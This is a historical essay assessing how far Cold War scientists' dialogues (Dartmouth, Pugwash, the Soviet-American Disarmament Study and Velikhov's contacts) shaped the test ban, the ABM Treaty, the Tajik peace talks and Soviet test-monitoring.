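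The Charles F. Kettering Foundation, based in Ohio, later took over from Ford. It sponsored the seventh conference, which returned to Dartmouth in 1972, and by 1984 it was running the series. The Kettering Foundation's *Breaking Barriers in United States-Russia Relations* says that both sides should share the financing as well as the agenda, so that neither does the other a favour. Kettering is an operating foundation, meaning it runs its own programmes, and it came to convene the American side as well as fund it. It also published Stewart's history, so that account may not be impartial.

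### Smaller groups for arms control

Richard Leghorn, an arms control specialist who had taken part in the first Dartmouth meeting, soon began trying to organise smaller talks with the Soviets on disarmament alone. According to the archive guide *RG XXI-B*, he chaired a committee on the project in 1961 at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The project had no funding until 1963, when the Harvard chemist Paul Doty took over and the Ford Foundation agreed to pay. Members usually called it the Soviet-American Disarmament Study, or SADS. Their partner in Moscow was Mikhail Millionshchikov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

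The two sides first met in Cambridge for two weeks in June 1964. They talked off the record about international tensions, the spread of nuclear weapons and missile defences. They met again in Moscow in 1965. The Americans then decided to rely mainly on Pugwash for a few years, since Soviet scientists were finding it easier to attend. The group still met in Moscow in December 1967, and regular bilateral meetings resumed in 1969.

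The American participants had good access to their government. The National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, lists Wiesner and Franklin Long among the American delegates in December 1967. Wiesner had left the White House by then, and Long, a chemist, was serving on the President's Science Advisory Committee. Doty had been a member of the same committee. They could pass on what they heard without any special arrangement. The committee also briefed participants in Washington before some of its meetings abroad.

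The group depended on a few individuals and a single funder. When Millionshchikov died in 1973, that year's meeting was delayed until the following February. Ford extended its grant several times, but the money ran out after a meeting in Moscow in August 1975, and the Academy's committee stopped work.

In 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences set up the Committee on International Security and Arms Control, a successor of sorts to Pugwash. The committee met regularly with a counterpart group from the Soviet Academy throughout the 1980s. Unlike Pugwash, it had the backing of the Academy, the country's official adviser on science, which made the charge that its members were Soviet dupes harder to sustain.

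### What can Dartmouth take credit for?

According to Stewart, the Dartmouth organisers hoped to shape the ideas that officials on both sides drew on, but never expected to influence official policy directly. Even this took time, because the party's International Department wanted a platform for the Soviet line. Yuri Zhukov, a commentator for *Pravda*, was its best-known voice at the meetings. By the early 1980s, the participants had agreed to confine speeches like his to the first hour of a plenary session.

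The fullest history of the conference is James Voorhees's *Dialogue Sustained* (2002). Its publisher, the United States Institute of Peace, says that the conference's impact "can never be measured precisely, but it was substantial". This is weak evidence, since an impact that can't be measured precisely might also be small. The book's contributors also had ties to the conference. Voorhees was an associate of the Kettering Foundation, and Harold Saunders, who helped draw out the lessons, was the foundation's director of international affairs and had led part of the dialogue.

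Shortly before the 1972 meeting, Moscow imposed a heavy tax on educated emigrants, which fell mainly on Jews, and Jewish students at Dartmouth protested quietly during the conference. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Dartmouth Gives Its Name to US-Soviet Understanding* says that reports soon followed of the Soviets relaxing the tax, at least for a time. Cousins telephoned the college's president to say he was convinced that Moscow was responding to the students and the American delegates.

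The protest at Dartmouth may have helped a little, but Senator Henry Jackson was already leading a campaign in Congress to deny the Soviet Union trade benefits unless it let people leave. The Soviet leadership wanted those benefits, so it had a strong reason to relax the tax even without the protest.

### The Tajik civil war

Dartmouth's best evidence comes from the civil war in Tajikistan, a former Soviet republic in Central Asia. In 1981 the conference set up a task force on regional conflicts. Its American chairman was Saunders, who had just left government after years of work on the Arab–Israeli negotiations, and its first Soviet chairman was Yevgeny Primakov, later Russia's prime minister. The task force survived the end of the Soviet Union, and in 1993 three American and three Russian members brought together people from the warring sides in Tajikistan. Estimates of the number killed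 there ranged from 25,000 to 200,000, and about one person in seven had fled their homes.

According to Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding charity, the organisers approached more than a hundred Tajiks to find participants who could listen to opposing views. Most of those they chose came from the second or third level of authority, where people could explore ideas more freely than the leaders could.

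According to Saunders's account in *Interactive Conflict Resolution* (Saunders, Diamond and colleagues, 2000), the first three meetings, between March and August 1993, dealt mostly with grievances. At the end of the third, one participant said that they should instead be working on how to start negotiations so that the refugees could go home. In November the government's supporters objected that it was unclear whom the government would invite, because the opposition was scattered across several countries and had no common programme.

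A month later opposition leaders met in Tehran, agreed on a platform and set up a coordinating centre in Moscow. Two members of the dialogue signed the platform, and four joined the centre's steering group. They presented the platform at the dialogue's next meeting, in January 1994. The government's supporters questioned them for two days, then said they would report that a basis for negotiation existed. Three weeks later the government agreed to talks under the United Nations. The foreign minister at the time later said the dialogue had helped persuade sceptics that the two sides could work together.

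Three participants became delegates in the official talks, which produced a peace agreement in June 1997. The agreement contained several ideas from the dialogue's joint memoranda, and participants later helped run the commission that oversaw its implementation.

This evidence is unusually good because it includes dates, written proposals, and people who sat in both the unofficial and the official talks, so a reader can follow an idea from one to the other. Saunders is careful not to claim that the dialogue produced the negotiations, only that its members played a significant part. The main gap is that he does not show how long the government would have held out without the dialogue, given that a UN envoy was already pressing both sides to talk.

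Other studies give the dialogue less weight. The UK government's *Tajikistan case study* emphasises that foreign powers pushed the government into the settlement after 1996, and describes the influence of outsiders working through the UN and Dartmouth talks as informal and indirect. The United States Institute of Peace (2023) agrees that unofficial channels helped lead to the 1997 agreement, but finds that the agreement failed to lay the foundations for a just and inclusive peace. Both assessments are compatible with Saunders's account if the dialogue mattered most in the winter of 1993–94, when it helped the opposition become a party the government could negotiate with, and less by 1997, when other influences were much stronger.

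The case is weaker evidence about dialogue between rival nuclear states than its place in Dartmouth's history suggests, because the Americans and Russians who ran the talks were mediating together, and neither country was negotiating over its own weapons. The mediators did, however, already know how to run a meeting together from their twelve years in the task force.

### Vietnam, China and Henry Kissinger

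Supporters of Pugwash also credit it with influence outside arms control. In June 1967 members meeting in Paris discussed how to start peace talks between the United States and North Vietnam. Two Frenchmen, the biologist Herbert Marcovitch and Raymond Aubrac, agreed to carry a message to Hanoi. Aubrac was an old friend of Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese president. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, became their link to the Johnson administration, which code-named the contact Pennsylvania.

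The Frenchmen saw Ho in July. Washington then offered, through them, to stop bombing the North if Hanoi would promptly begin productive talks. In August, just as the Frenchmen hoped to go back, American aircraft attacked targets in and around Hanoi, and the North Vietnamese refused them visas. Messages continued to pass through Paris until October, when Hanoi rejected further contact.

British Pugwash, the organisation's UK branch, presents this contact as a success. It quotes Robert McNamara, the defense secretary at the time, as later saying that the contact laid "the foundation for the start of the negotiations" in Paris. McNamara had first-hand knowledge, though he was involved in Pugwash himself by the time he said this. His view has some support, since Johnson made the same offer publicly in September 1967, and terms the administration had worked out for a private exchange became its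 stated policy. But the Paris talks began only in May 1968, after the Tet offensive had turned many Americans against the war and Johnson had cut back the bombing without first getting a promise from Hanoi.

Pugwash's contribution was to bring together people who could reach both governments. The contact became a backchannel once Kissinger was passing on messages that Washington had approved, and it failed for reasons no intermediary could have fixed.

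The claim about China is weaker. It rests on what Antonín Šnejdárek told Kissinger in Prague in 1967 about Soviet fears of an American opening to China. The American Academy's archive has a folder of the two men's letters from that year about a conference in Czechoslovakia, filed with the papers of Doty's study group. This suggests that the Ford-funded group, and not only Pugwash, helped to keep them in touch. But the letters do not show that Šnejdárek's remark affected a White House decision years later.

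In October 1967, more than a year before he hired Kissinger, Richard Nixon wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should not leave China outside the family of nations forever. What Kissinger heard in Prague may have helped him see how much an opening to China would worry Moscow, but Nixon was already looking for one.

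## Did Pugwash help bring about the treaties of 1963 and 1972?

Pugwash's reputation for changing policy rests mainly on two treaties. In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the Americans and Soviets limited their defences against each other's nuclear missiles. In its newsletter, Pugwash (1976) counted its work on both treaties among its "positive contributions", while admitting that almost twenty years of effort had done little to lessen the danger of nuclear war.

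Outside opinion on Pugwash's influence varies. Karnofsky thought *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019), a survey of what historians have written about the conferences, made a "fairly strong case" that they had influenced international politics. Part of that case is that people closely involved in negotiating each treaty credited Pugwash directly, though Karnofsky does not name them. Kubbig (1998), using sources earlier scholars had neglected, found that the conferences were an important forum but had clear limits. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in a book about the organisation, write of its "modest impact on world politics".

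Negotiators can reliably report which ideas were circulating, but they can't easily know what the other government would have done if the scientists had never met. Rubinson's review also notes that better evidence is hard to find, since the meetings were private and Pugwash has no institutional archive.

A test ban proposal by Pugwash scientists became a Soviet negotiating position within months, but the 1963 treaty did not use it. The 1972 ABM Treaty did reflect an argument that American scientists had been making to their Soviet colleagues, but nobody has shown how that argument reached the people who made the decision.

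### Inspectors, earthquakes and spies

Test-ban negotiators had to decide how each side would catch the other cheating. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris across borders, where distant instruments can detect it. An underground explosion mostly shakes the ground, and seismologists abroad could not always tell a small one from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* gives an early estimate of perhaps 100 visits a year, even if explosions below five kilotons, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb, were ignored.

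American opponents of a ban made the problem look even worse by arguing that the Soviets could set off a bomb in a huge, deep cavern and so shrink its seismic signal by a factor of 300. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) call this an exaggeration in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, although all three are physicists who later worked for a complete ban.

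The Soviets suspected that the inspectors would be spies. According to the Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory, a research centre at Columbia University, the Soviets objected to accepting inspections before any commitment to a treaty. The Americans wanted controls settled before they signed anything, because they feared that a closed society could test in secret and pull ahead. In 1957 Moscow surprised a United Nations subcommittee in London by agreeing to control posts on Soviet territory, but the two sides still could not agree on inspections.

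### The black-box proposal

Pugwash held two conferences in England in the late summer of 1962. The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote in *Pugwash 1962* (Dyson, 1962) that the Cambridge meeting in August was small, informal and about disarmament, while the London meeting in September was quite different in character. Three American and three Soviet scientists who attended that year proposed sealed, unmanned stations, soon called "black boxes", that would record tremors from inside a country.

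The sealed boxes were meant to provide better data without letting foreign inspectors roam the country, where they might look at missile bases. A seismometer fairly close to a tremor usually gets a clearer record than one on another continent, so fewer tremors would remain unexplained and need a visit. The seal would help show whether anyone had tampered with the instruments.

Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, was polite but doubtful when asked about the boxes in the House of Commons on 22 November (Hansard, 1962). He thought any idea that narrowed the gap with the Soviet Union deserved study. But he said it would take a very large number of boxes to make a real difference, people would have to service and replace them, and the Soviets might interfere with the readings, which experts called "spoofing". Even if the boxes worked, Britain would still want on-site inspections.

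Within another month the Soviet government had proposed its own version, with three boxes on Soviet territory and access for international personnel. Joseph Godber, a Foreign Office minister, gave the British view in a written answer on 19 December (Hansard, 1962). He said such stations could help to detect tremors and, to some degree, to identify them, but could not identify every one, so some inspections would still be necessary. The Americans took much the same position. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported in March 1963 that the Soviet government favoured the boxes as a way out of the impasse, while the US government cautiously regarded them as a supplement to inspections and to its own detection systems.

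Scientists put forward the idea in about September, and by December it was a Soviet proposal. The dates make this one of the clearest known cases of an idea passing from a Cold War dialogue to a government, but they don't show who thought of it. Soviet delegations travelled with the party's permission, and the Soviet scientists may have brought the plan with them. In that case, Pugwash made a smaller but still useful contribution by giving Moscow a convenient place to test the idea.

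In any case, the boxes did not resolve the disagreement over inspections. In January 1963 the Soviet Union agreed to three inspections a year, the number it had proposed between 1959 and 1961. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, the Americans came down from ten or twelve to ten and then to seven. A settlement seemed possible for a few weeks, but the talks stalled. The number of boxes had also been a problem, because Moscow was offering three and Macmillan had said that only a very large number would help.

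### A treaty that did not need the boxes

The treaty that the three governments signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could look for such tests from outside the other's country, so the treaty required neither inspectors nor black boxes. The governments had avoided the problem the six scientists were trying to solve.

Pugwash did not invent the partial ban that got round this obstacle either. The United States and Britain offered a draft of one at the Geneva disarmament talks on 27 August 1962, while the Cambridge conference was still in session. Khrushchev rejected it then but took up the idea the following July. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had by then given both sides a strong reason to show that they could agree on something. British Pugwash claims that links between American and Soviet scientists served as an unofficial channel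 during the crisis, but gives no example of a message that passed through them.

Public anger about fallout had been building for longer. In March 1954 the American Bravo test at Bikini Atoll produced an explosion equal to 15 million tons of TNT. Its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew died. By the end of 1962, nuclear tests had a combined force of more than 500 million tons of TNT. A survey of baby teeth in St Louis drew attention to radioactive strontium, which the body takes up much as it does calcium.

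The physicist Frank von Hippel traced the partial ban to this opposition in a talk to a Pugwash meeting in Hiroshima, *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (von Hippel, 2025). He called the ban "an environmental, not an arms-control Treaty", because testing carried on underground. His account is more persuasive because he was telling a Pugwash audience about scientists' achievements and still did not credit the conferences with a part in this one.

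The scientists he did mention were Linus Pauling and Andrei Sakharov. Pauling, an American chemist, protested outside the White House. Sakharov had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and had access to leaders that most Pugwash scientists lacked, but Khrushchev ignored his pleas for fewer large tests.

Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, gives more credit and lists restraints on nuclear testing among the successes or partial successes of scientists and activists working across the Cold War divide. Pugwash may have contributed to a general feeling among scientists that testing should stop. The black-box proposal also kept a complete ban under discussion for another winter and led officials to study what unmanned stations could do. But even allowing foreign equipment on Soviet soil was not a new concession, since Moscow had accepted control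 posts in principle five years earlier. The partial ban would very probably have come about in 1963 without the proposal.

### Why a defence could be dangerous

Pugwash has a stronger claim to have helped bring about the 1972 ABM Treaty, which barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building missile defences for their whole territory. The treaty allowed each country two defensive sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The treaty remained in force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

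In the mid-1960s, the Soviet view was that missile defence was harmless. Yuri Nazarkin, a Soviet diplomat who later led his country's delegation at nuclear arms talks, sums up this view in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021) as "Defense is moral and offense is immoral". Many American scientists, however, had come to think that missile defence could make war more likely.

Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack would destroy 800 of the victim's. Without defences, the victim could fire its remaining 200 at the attacker's cities, and that prospect should deter either side from attacking. But if each side also has 300 interceptors that never miss, the attacker can stop all 200 warheads and escape unharmed. In a crisis, each government would then have a reason to strike first, even if neither wanted a war.

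Defences also give each side a reason to build more weapons. To get 200 warheads past a rival's 300 interceptors, a country that has been attacked needs 500 to survive the attack. If only one in five survives, it must start with 2,500, which is 1,500 more than the 1,000 it would need if the rival had no interceptors. The rival will want to build more warheads for the same reason. Both sides end up paying for interceptors and extra warheads without being any safer than before.

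No real interceptor was nearly that reliable. But military planners tend to assume the other side's weapons will work, so a poor defence can have much the same effect as a good one. The Soviet Union began deploying interceptors around Moscow in 1962–63 and eventually built 64. According to von Hippel, the Americans responded by developing missiles that each carried several warheads, which added thousands of warheads to their arsenal.

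### How the argument reached Soviet scientists

The claim that Pugwash helped produce the ABM Treaty has four parts: that American scientists came to believe missile defences were dangerous, that they persuaded influential Soviet scientists, that those scientists took the argument to their leaders, and that the leaders agreed to limits because of it. The evidence for each part is weaker than for the one before.

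The Americans almost certainly held this view, but they got it from American discussions of nuclear strategy, not from Pugwash. These discussions included an arms control seminar that Harvard and MIT ran in about 1960. Evangelista lists Paul Doty, Jerome Wiesner, Henry Kissinger and the economist Thomas Schelling among its participants. The Pugwash conferences spread an existing idea, so they are not evidence for the common claim that rivals who meet in private will come up with new solutions.

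Teaching strategy to the Soviets was slow work. Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, described his efforts at the two conferences of 1962 in his private notes, *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* (Brennan, 1963). His subjects were mobile missiles and remote locks on nuclear weapons, but the method was much the same for missile defence. He would explain an idea over lunch or in a quiet conversation, sketch it on scrap paper and make sure the Soviet listener took the paper away.

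Brennan got a proper discussion only from Lev Artsimovich, who worked on nuclear fusion. Artsimovich looked at the sketch of a bomb that only a distant headquarters could unlock, and pointed out within a minute that the headquarters would become an attractive target. Nikolai Talensky, a general who wrote on military affairs, pocketed the notes on mobile missiles but did not seem to have understood them. When Brennan described the remote locks to Igor Tamm, a physicist, Tamm replied with something about general disarmament. Brennan thought most of the Soviet delegates who could read English were unfamiliar with Western writing on strategy.

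Von Hippel's 1989 article names Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov as scientists who later helped persuade their government to accept limits on missile defence. Its source for this is a footnote by Raymond Garthoff, a former member of the American delegation to the arms talks.

The evidence about Millionshchikov is better. He led the Soviet delegation to Pugwash and argued for Soviet missile defences at its January 1964 conference in Udaipur, India. Over the following months he met American scientists again, less formally. According to British Pugwash, he later recorded that he had privately come to oppose such systems during a Pugwash meeting that year. Two Americans who met him before and after the change also attributed it to these conversations.

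This is unusually good evidence that a dialogue changed someone's mind, because Millionshchikov's earlier and later views are only months apart and he and the Americans gave the same explanation for the change. But the accounts were given after the fact and differ in detail. Millionshchikov did not oppose missile defence in public until the Pugwash conference at Sochi in 1969, a month before the official Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki. His government had already agreed to discuss the subject, so his speech may have reflected Soviet policy rather than influenced it.

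Other Soviet scientists seem to have changed their minds too. In 1983 a committee of them wrote to the FAS, crediting American physicists with an important part in turning leading Soviet physicists against missile defence in the late 1960s. According to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms Control Advisers*, the Americans' lesson was that missile defences would set off an arms race and would be futile, because simple countermeasures could defeat them. Soviet testimony of this kind is rare, but the committee had a reason to be complimentary. President Reagan had just proposed a new missile defence, and the committee wanted to know whether the Americans still opposed such systems.

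In Peace Magazine's *The impact of Pugwash*, Joseph Rotblat, Pugwash's main organiser, similarly described its early years as largely a process of educating Soviet and American scientists. He thought this education sometimes had an effect quickly, as it had with missile defence, and sometimes only much later.

These scientists might have changed their minds anyway. While researching *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista found that some Soviet citizens who never attended Pugwash came to oppose missile defence by thinking about it and reading American articles. But they were unusually independent people. American articles mostly discussed American interests, which gave a senior Soviet scientist little reason to change his mind. At a meeting, an American he had known for years could explain why restraint was in the Soviet interest too and answer his objections.

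There were almost no other places for such conversations when Pugwash began. Much of the later persuasion took place in smaller meetings, especially those of Doty's Soviet-American study group, so credit belongs to a network of contacts, not just the main conferences. The talks probably changed Soviet scientists' views, or at least changed them sooner than would have happened otherwise.

### From the Academy to the Kremlin

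There is very little direct evidence that these scientists put the case against missile defence to Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, or Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister. Evangelista's argument that they influenced the leadership rests mostly on circumstantial evidence.

The Soviet scientists had personal and institutional ties to political leaders and to members of the Soviet commission on arms control, and their superiors at the Soviet Academy of Sciences had closer ones. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*, the American physicist Richard Garwin recalls that Doty's group held sessions in the Presidium, the Academy's governing body.

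The Soviet government also followed Pugwash's discussions. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official argued against them, and political leaders learned of the disagreement. Soviet officials attended the study group's meeting in Moscow that December. One Soviet participant in Pugwash worked for the KGB and could have reported directly to the leadership.

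Soviet representatives eventually began to give the American scientists' reasons for limiting missile defence, both in public and in private talks with the Americans. This suggests that Pugwash may have had some influence, since somebody must have explained the reasons to them. But a negotiator who wants an agreement may repeat the other side's reasons without believing them.

Soviet secrecy makes the gaps in the record hard to interpret. According to the notes of a conversation in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994), Evangelista found less in the Soviet archives than one might hope. A scientist could have raised missile defence with Brezhnev over dinner without anyone writing it down. The lack of a record is therefore at most weak evidence against Pugwash's influence, and no evidence for it.

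One document that did survive, in Millionshchikov's papers, is a draft memorandum to the Academy's Presidium dated 24 September 1972. It assesses Pugwash's first fifteen years, and Evangelista has translated parts of it. The draft credits participants with proposals that governments later examined and "used in working out international agreements and treaties", and it lists six such agreements: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Seabed Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the ABM Treaty and the first SALT agreement. According to another passage that Evangelista quotes, this was possible because people who knew the problems well met at Pugwash and could then "unofficially inform" the government bodies that dealt with those problems.

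The memorandum is valuable partly because Millionshchikov wrote it only four months after Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, before decades of hindsight could distort his memory. He knew both the conferences and the Soviet system, and he was writing for Soviet colleagues rather than Western donors. His description of how the information travelled also fits Evangelista's reconstruction.

But the memorandum was Millionshchikov's report on his own work to the institution that oversaw it. He had good reason to make the list of treaties long, since treaties the Soviet leadership had just signed were the safest proof of usefulness he could offer. His claim of six treaties in under ten years is hard to believe, particularly because one is the test ban, for which the best-known Pugwash proposal went unused. The memorandum is good evidence that Soviet scientists told officials what they had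 heard, but much weaker evidence that the officials acted on it.

### Other reasons for Soviet leaders to agree

Even if the scientists did reach Brezhnev and Kosygin, the two leaders could have heard the same argument from American officials. On 16 January 1964, the month of the Udaipur conference, William Foster, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had lunch with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. Foster argued that both countries could do without a major missile defence, which he thought would cost at least $15–20 billion. Nazarkin begins his history of the negotiations with this lunch. He writes that Moscow was unreceptive at first but that "in the long run, American reasons reached Soviet leaders", without saying who conveyed them.

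Official diplomacy did not work quickly. President Johnson and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, made the case to Kosygin in person at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, and Kosygin rejected it. This leaves open the possibility that the scientists helped. Soviet leaders had good reason to suspect a trick when the American government told them it would be wiser not to build a weapon, but a trusted Soviet physicist who had examined the argument could vouch for it. The officials and the scientists may each have made the other more persuasive.

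Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted almost any arms control agreement that would improve relations with the United States. Evangelista himself lists other influences on cooperation between the two countries, including the cost of the arms race, the Soviet memory of the Second World War and the rough equality of the two nuclear forces. These factors help explain why the leaders would sign an agreement, but not why they would give up missile defences in particular if they thought the defences would work.

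Soviet leaders may not have believed that missile defences were destabilising. By the early 1970s several Soviet missile defence projects had failed, and internal assessments had judged the technology unviable. If all of Brezhnev's technical advisers were pessimistic, a treaty limiting missile defences let him get an agreement while giving up little, and he could have signed it without accepting that such defences were destabilising.

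Evangelista believes that there was still a good deal of misplaced optimism about missile defence in Moscow. Nazarkin includes a recollection by another Soviet diplomat, Roland Timerbaev, that gives this some support. Timerbaev recalls that when the talks began, the Americans mainly wanted to limit missile defences. The Soviets were making progress with their own defences, so they preferred to limit offensive weapons, in which the Americans were far ahead. The two sides agreed only in May 1971 to concentrate on a permanent ABM treaty, together with some restrictions on offensive weapons. The Soviets' initial preference suggests that Moscow still saw some value in its defences at the end of the 1960s, though it could also have been a bargaining position.

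The explanations also overlap. American physicists had been telling their Soviet colleagues that missile defences were dangerous and that they would fail. So even if the leaders signed because they had lost faith in the technology, scientists who had been to Pugwash may have contributed to that loss. It is impossible to say how much, because Soviet engineers could also see their own failures.

A rough calculation gives a one in four chance that the leaders would not have signed without Pugwash and its offshoots. It assumes an even chance that they still had hopes for missile defence, since the evidence seems about evenly balanced. If they had none, they would have signed anyway. If they did, it assumes an even chance that the scientists' advice changed their minds and that nothing else would have done so. Someone who finds Evangelista's case convincing could reasonably put the overall probability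 near one in two, and a sceptic might say one in twenty. People who write that Pugwash "contributed" to the treaty could mean any of these. People study this case because it appears to have succeeded, so even the higher figures would not show what an ordinary dialogue achieves.

The scientists had their best chance of influencing policy because their advice came when their leaders already had other reasons to accept it. There is no sign that the two governments used Pugwash to exchange information about their missile defences or negotiate the treaty's terms, which they did through official negotiators. The conferences clearly built trust among scientists, but nothing suggests that this trust spread to officials or made either government more confident that the other would comply.

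The treaty also needed an American president willing to sign it, and Pugwash had less to do with that. In von Hippel's account, Johnson approved a national missile defence in 1967 after Nixon had made a political issue of a supposed gap with the Soviets. The Army then decided to put the interceptors, which carried nuclear warheads of up to five megatons, in the suburbs of big cities, and residents objected. Their opposition led Congress to start listening to American scientists who had argued at home for years that the system would be easy to defeat. Nixon eventually traded it for limits on the Soviet system.

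The treaty's direct effect on the arms race was probably small. In 1972 neither country had firm plans to defend against a full-scale attack by the other, and the Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s. The diplomatic effect was larger. The treaty and the accompanying agreement on offensive weapons were the first limits the two countries had negotiated on their strategic forces, and they made later talks easier. Both governments now said that missile defences could be destabilising, whatever they privately believed, and neither openly challenged the idea until Reagan proposed a space-based defence in 1983.

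## Did scientists' contacts change Soviet policy under Gorbachev?

In 1983, Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative. This prompted Yevgeny Velikhov, a Soviet fusion physicist, to form a committee of scientists, which wrote to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) that spring. Frank von Hippel, the Princeton physicist who chaired the FAS, helped write the reply. In November he and his colleagues flew to Moscow, where Velikhov met them.

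Velikhov was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, advised the party's Central Committee on high-technology weapons, and led the Soviet group that met the American National Academy's arms control committee. In December 1984 he went to London with Mikhail Gorbachev, then a rising member of the leadership, and he became a close adviser when Gorbachev took power in March 1985. The Americans had hoped the Soviet scientists were influential, but they had never heard of Gorbachev (von Hippel and Kurokawa, *Citizen Scientist*, 2019).

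Over the next few years these contacts brought American seismologists to Kazakhstan and an American radiation detector aboard a Soviet warship. Neither would have been likely without Velikhov. The evidence that the contacts changed Gorbachev's larger decisions is weaker, and most of it comes from the people involved.

### The test moratorium

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said the halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined it. The Reagan administration refused because it wanted to keep developing new weapons. American officials said the Soviets were giving up little because they had just finished a series of tests, and hinted that the Soviets might be cheating with small explosions in Kazakhstan.

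That October, Velikhov met von Hippel at a conference in Copenhagen and suggested inviting foreign monitors. Velikhov later said he had discussed the idea with Gorbachev before leaving Moscow. If so, Gorbachev was open to foreign monitoring before any American group had offered to do it. Von Hippel returned home to look for a group that would.

Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was already working on a similar plan. He wanted seismic stations around both countries' main test sites, because he thought nobody would pay for a scheme that seemed to favour Moscow. In Hughes (2026), *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran*, he recalls drafting identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev that January. A Soviet diplomat in Washington insisted that the letters also call on Reagan to join the moratorium, and Cochran dropped the idea.

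Velikhov and von Hippel held a workshop in Moscow in May 1986 to choose a partner. An international group of parliamentarians could not monitor the Soviet site unless the United States joined the moratorium, and the administration would not let the US Geological Survey take part. That left the NRDC, and on 28 May Velikhov and its chairman, Adrian DeWind, signed an agreement to set up three jointly staffed stations around each country's test site. Velikhov wanted the Americans back in about a month.

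### Who paid for the seismic stations

American foundations paid most of the American share of the cost. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger et al., 1987), written by the seismologists who ran the stations, lists the main donors: the MacArthur Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation, the Ploughshares Fund, the W. Alton Jones Foundation, the J. M. Kaplan Fund, the Columbia Foundation and one anonymous donor. The Soviets built the permanent stations and supplied their power.

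In a talk the following year, *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987), Cochran said the NRDC had raised about $1 million in three weeks. Almost forty years later, he remembered leaving a single meeting of funders with half a million dollars from each of three foundations. The earlier figure is probably more accurate. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first year's cost at $2.4 million.

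The speed of the fundraising impressed Velikhov, who then created a foundation in Moscow that he hoped American foundations would finance. Von Hippel and the other American board members left after a couple of years because they believed one of its managers was corrupt and Velikhov would not dismiss him.

### Did Gorbachev approve?

The Americans reached Moscow in early July with 20 tons of equipment and learned there that they did not have permission to go to Kazakhstan. Velikhov was in hospital. Cochran negotiated a memorandum stating that the project did not need to record nuclear tests, and the authorities then let the team leave. The team set up the first station on 9 July, about 200 kilometres from the test site, and by the end of August there were three.

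In von Hippel's account, the Politburo then discussed the project, and hardliners objected strongly to letting foreigners in while the Americans gave nothing in return. Afterwards Gorbachev suggested to Velikhov that they not go ahead, and Velikhov replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there."

Velikhov gave Spencer a less dramatic account in *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*. He said the Politburo wanted more study and the defence ministry talked of high treason. When he asked Gorbachev what to do, Gorbachev made no final decision but left him "more or less freedom". Cochran's accounts also conflict. In 1987 he said Velikhov had obtained government approval for the basic idea before signing, but in 2026 he said Velikhov never got all the permissions he needed.

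Both versions of the Politburo story come from Velikhov, so they do not corroborate each other. In both, the leadership was divided and Velikhov acted before it had reached a decision. An adviser with that much access could act first and leave the leaders of a secretive state to deal with the result, which fits Evangelista's argument that a closed system can be easier to influence.

### What the instruments showed

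Opponents of a test ban said the Soviets could hide a small test by setting it off during an earthquake. In July 1986, Velikhov had von Hippel answer this argument in front of Gorbachev, using a 1979 recording from a Norwegian seismic array. At low frequencies, the recording showed only an earthquake. But an earthquake's signal is weak at higher frequencies, so a half-kiloton Soviet test stood out clearly once seismologists had filtered out the low ones. Gorbachev was reserved, but the meeting was on the front page of *Pravda* the next day.

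The Kazakh stations were designed to use the same effect much closer to the test site. The team began with borrowed surface instruments and later put high-frequency seismometers in boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, where noise was lower. In September 1987 the scientists tested the stations with chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons (0.01 and 0.02 kilotons).

Three seismic stations could not monitor the whole Soviet Union. Cochran cited a calculation that forty stations, twenty-five of them on Soviet territory, could verify a ban on tests above one kiloton, even if the Soviets muffled the explosions in caverns. Early data from Kazakhstan were consistent with the calculation's assumptions about how well the signals travelled.

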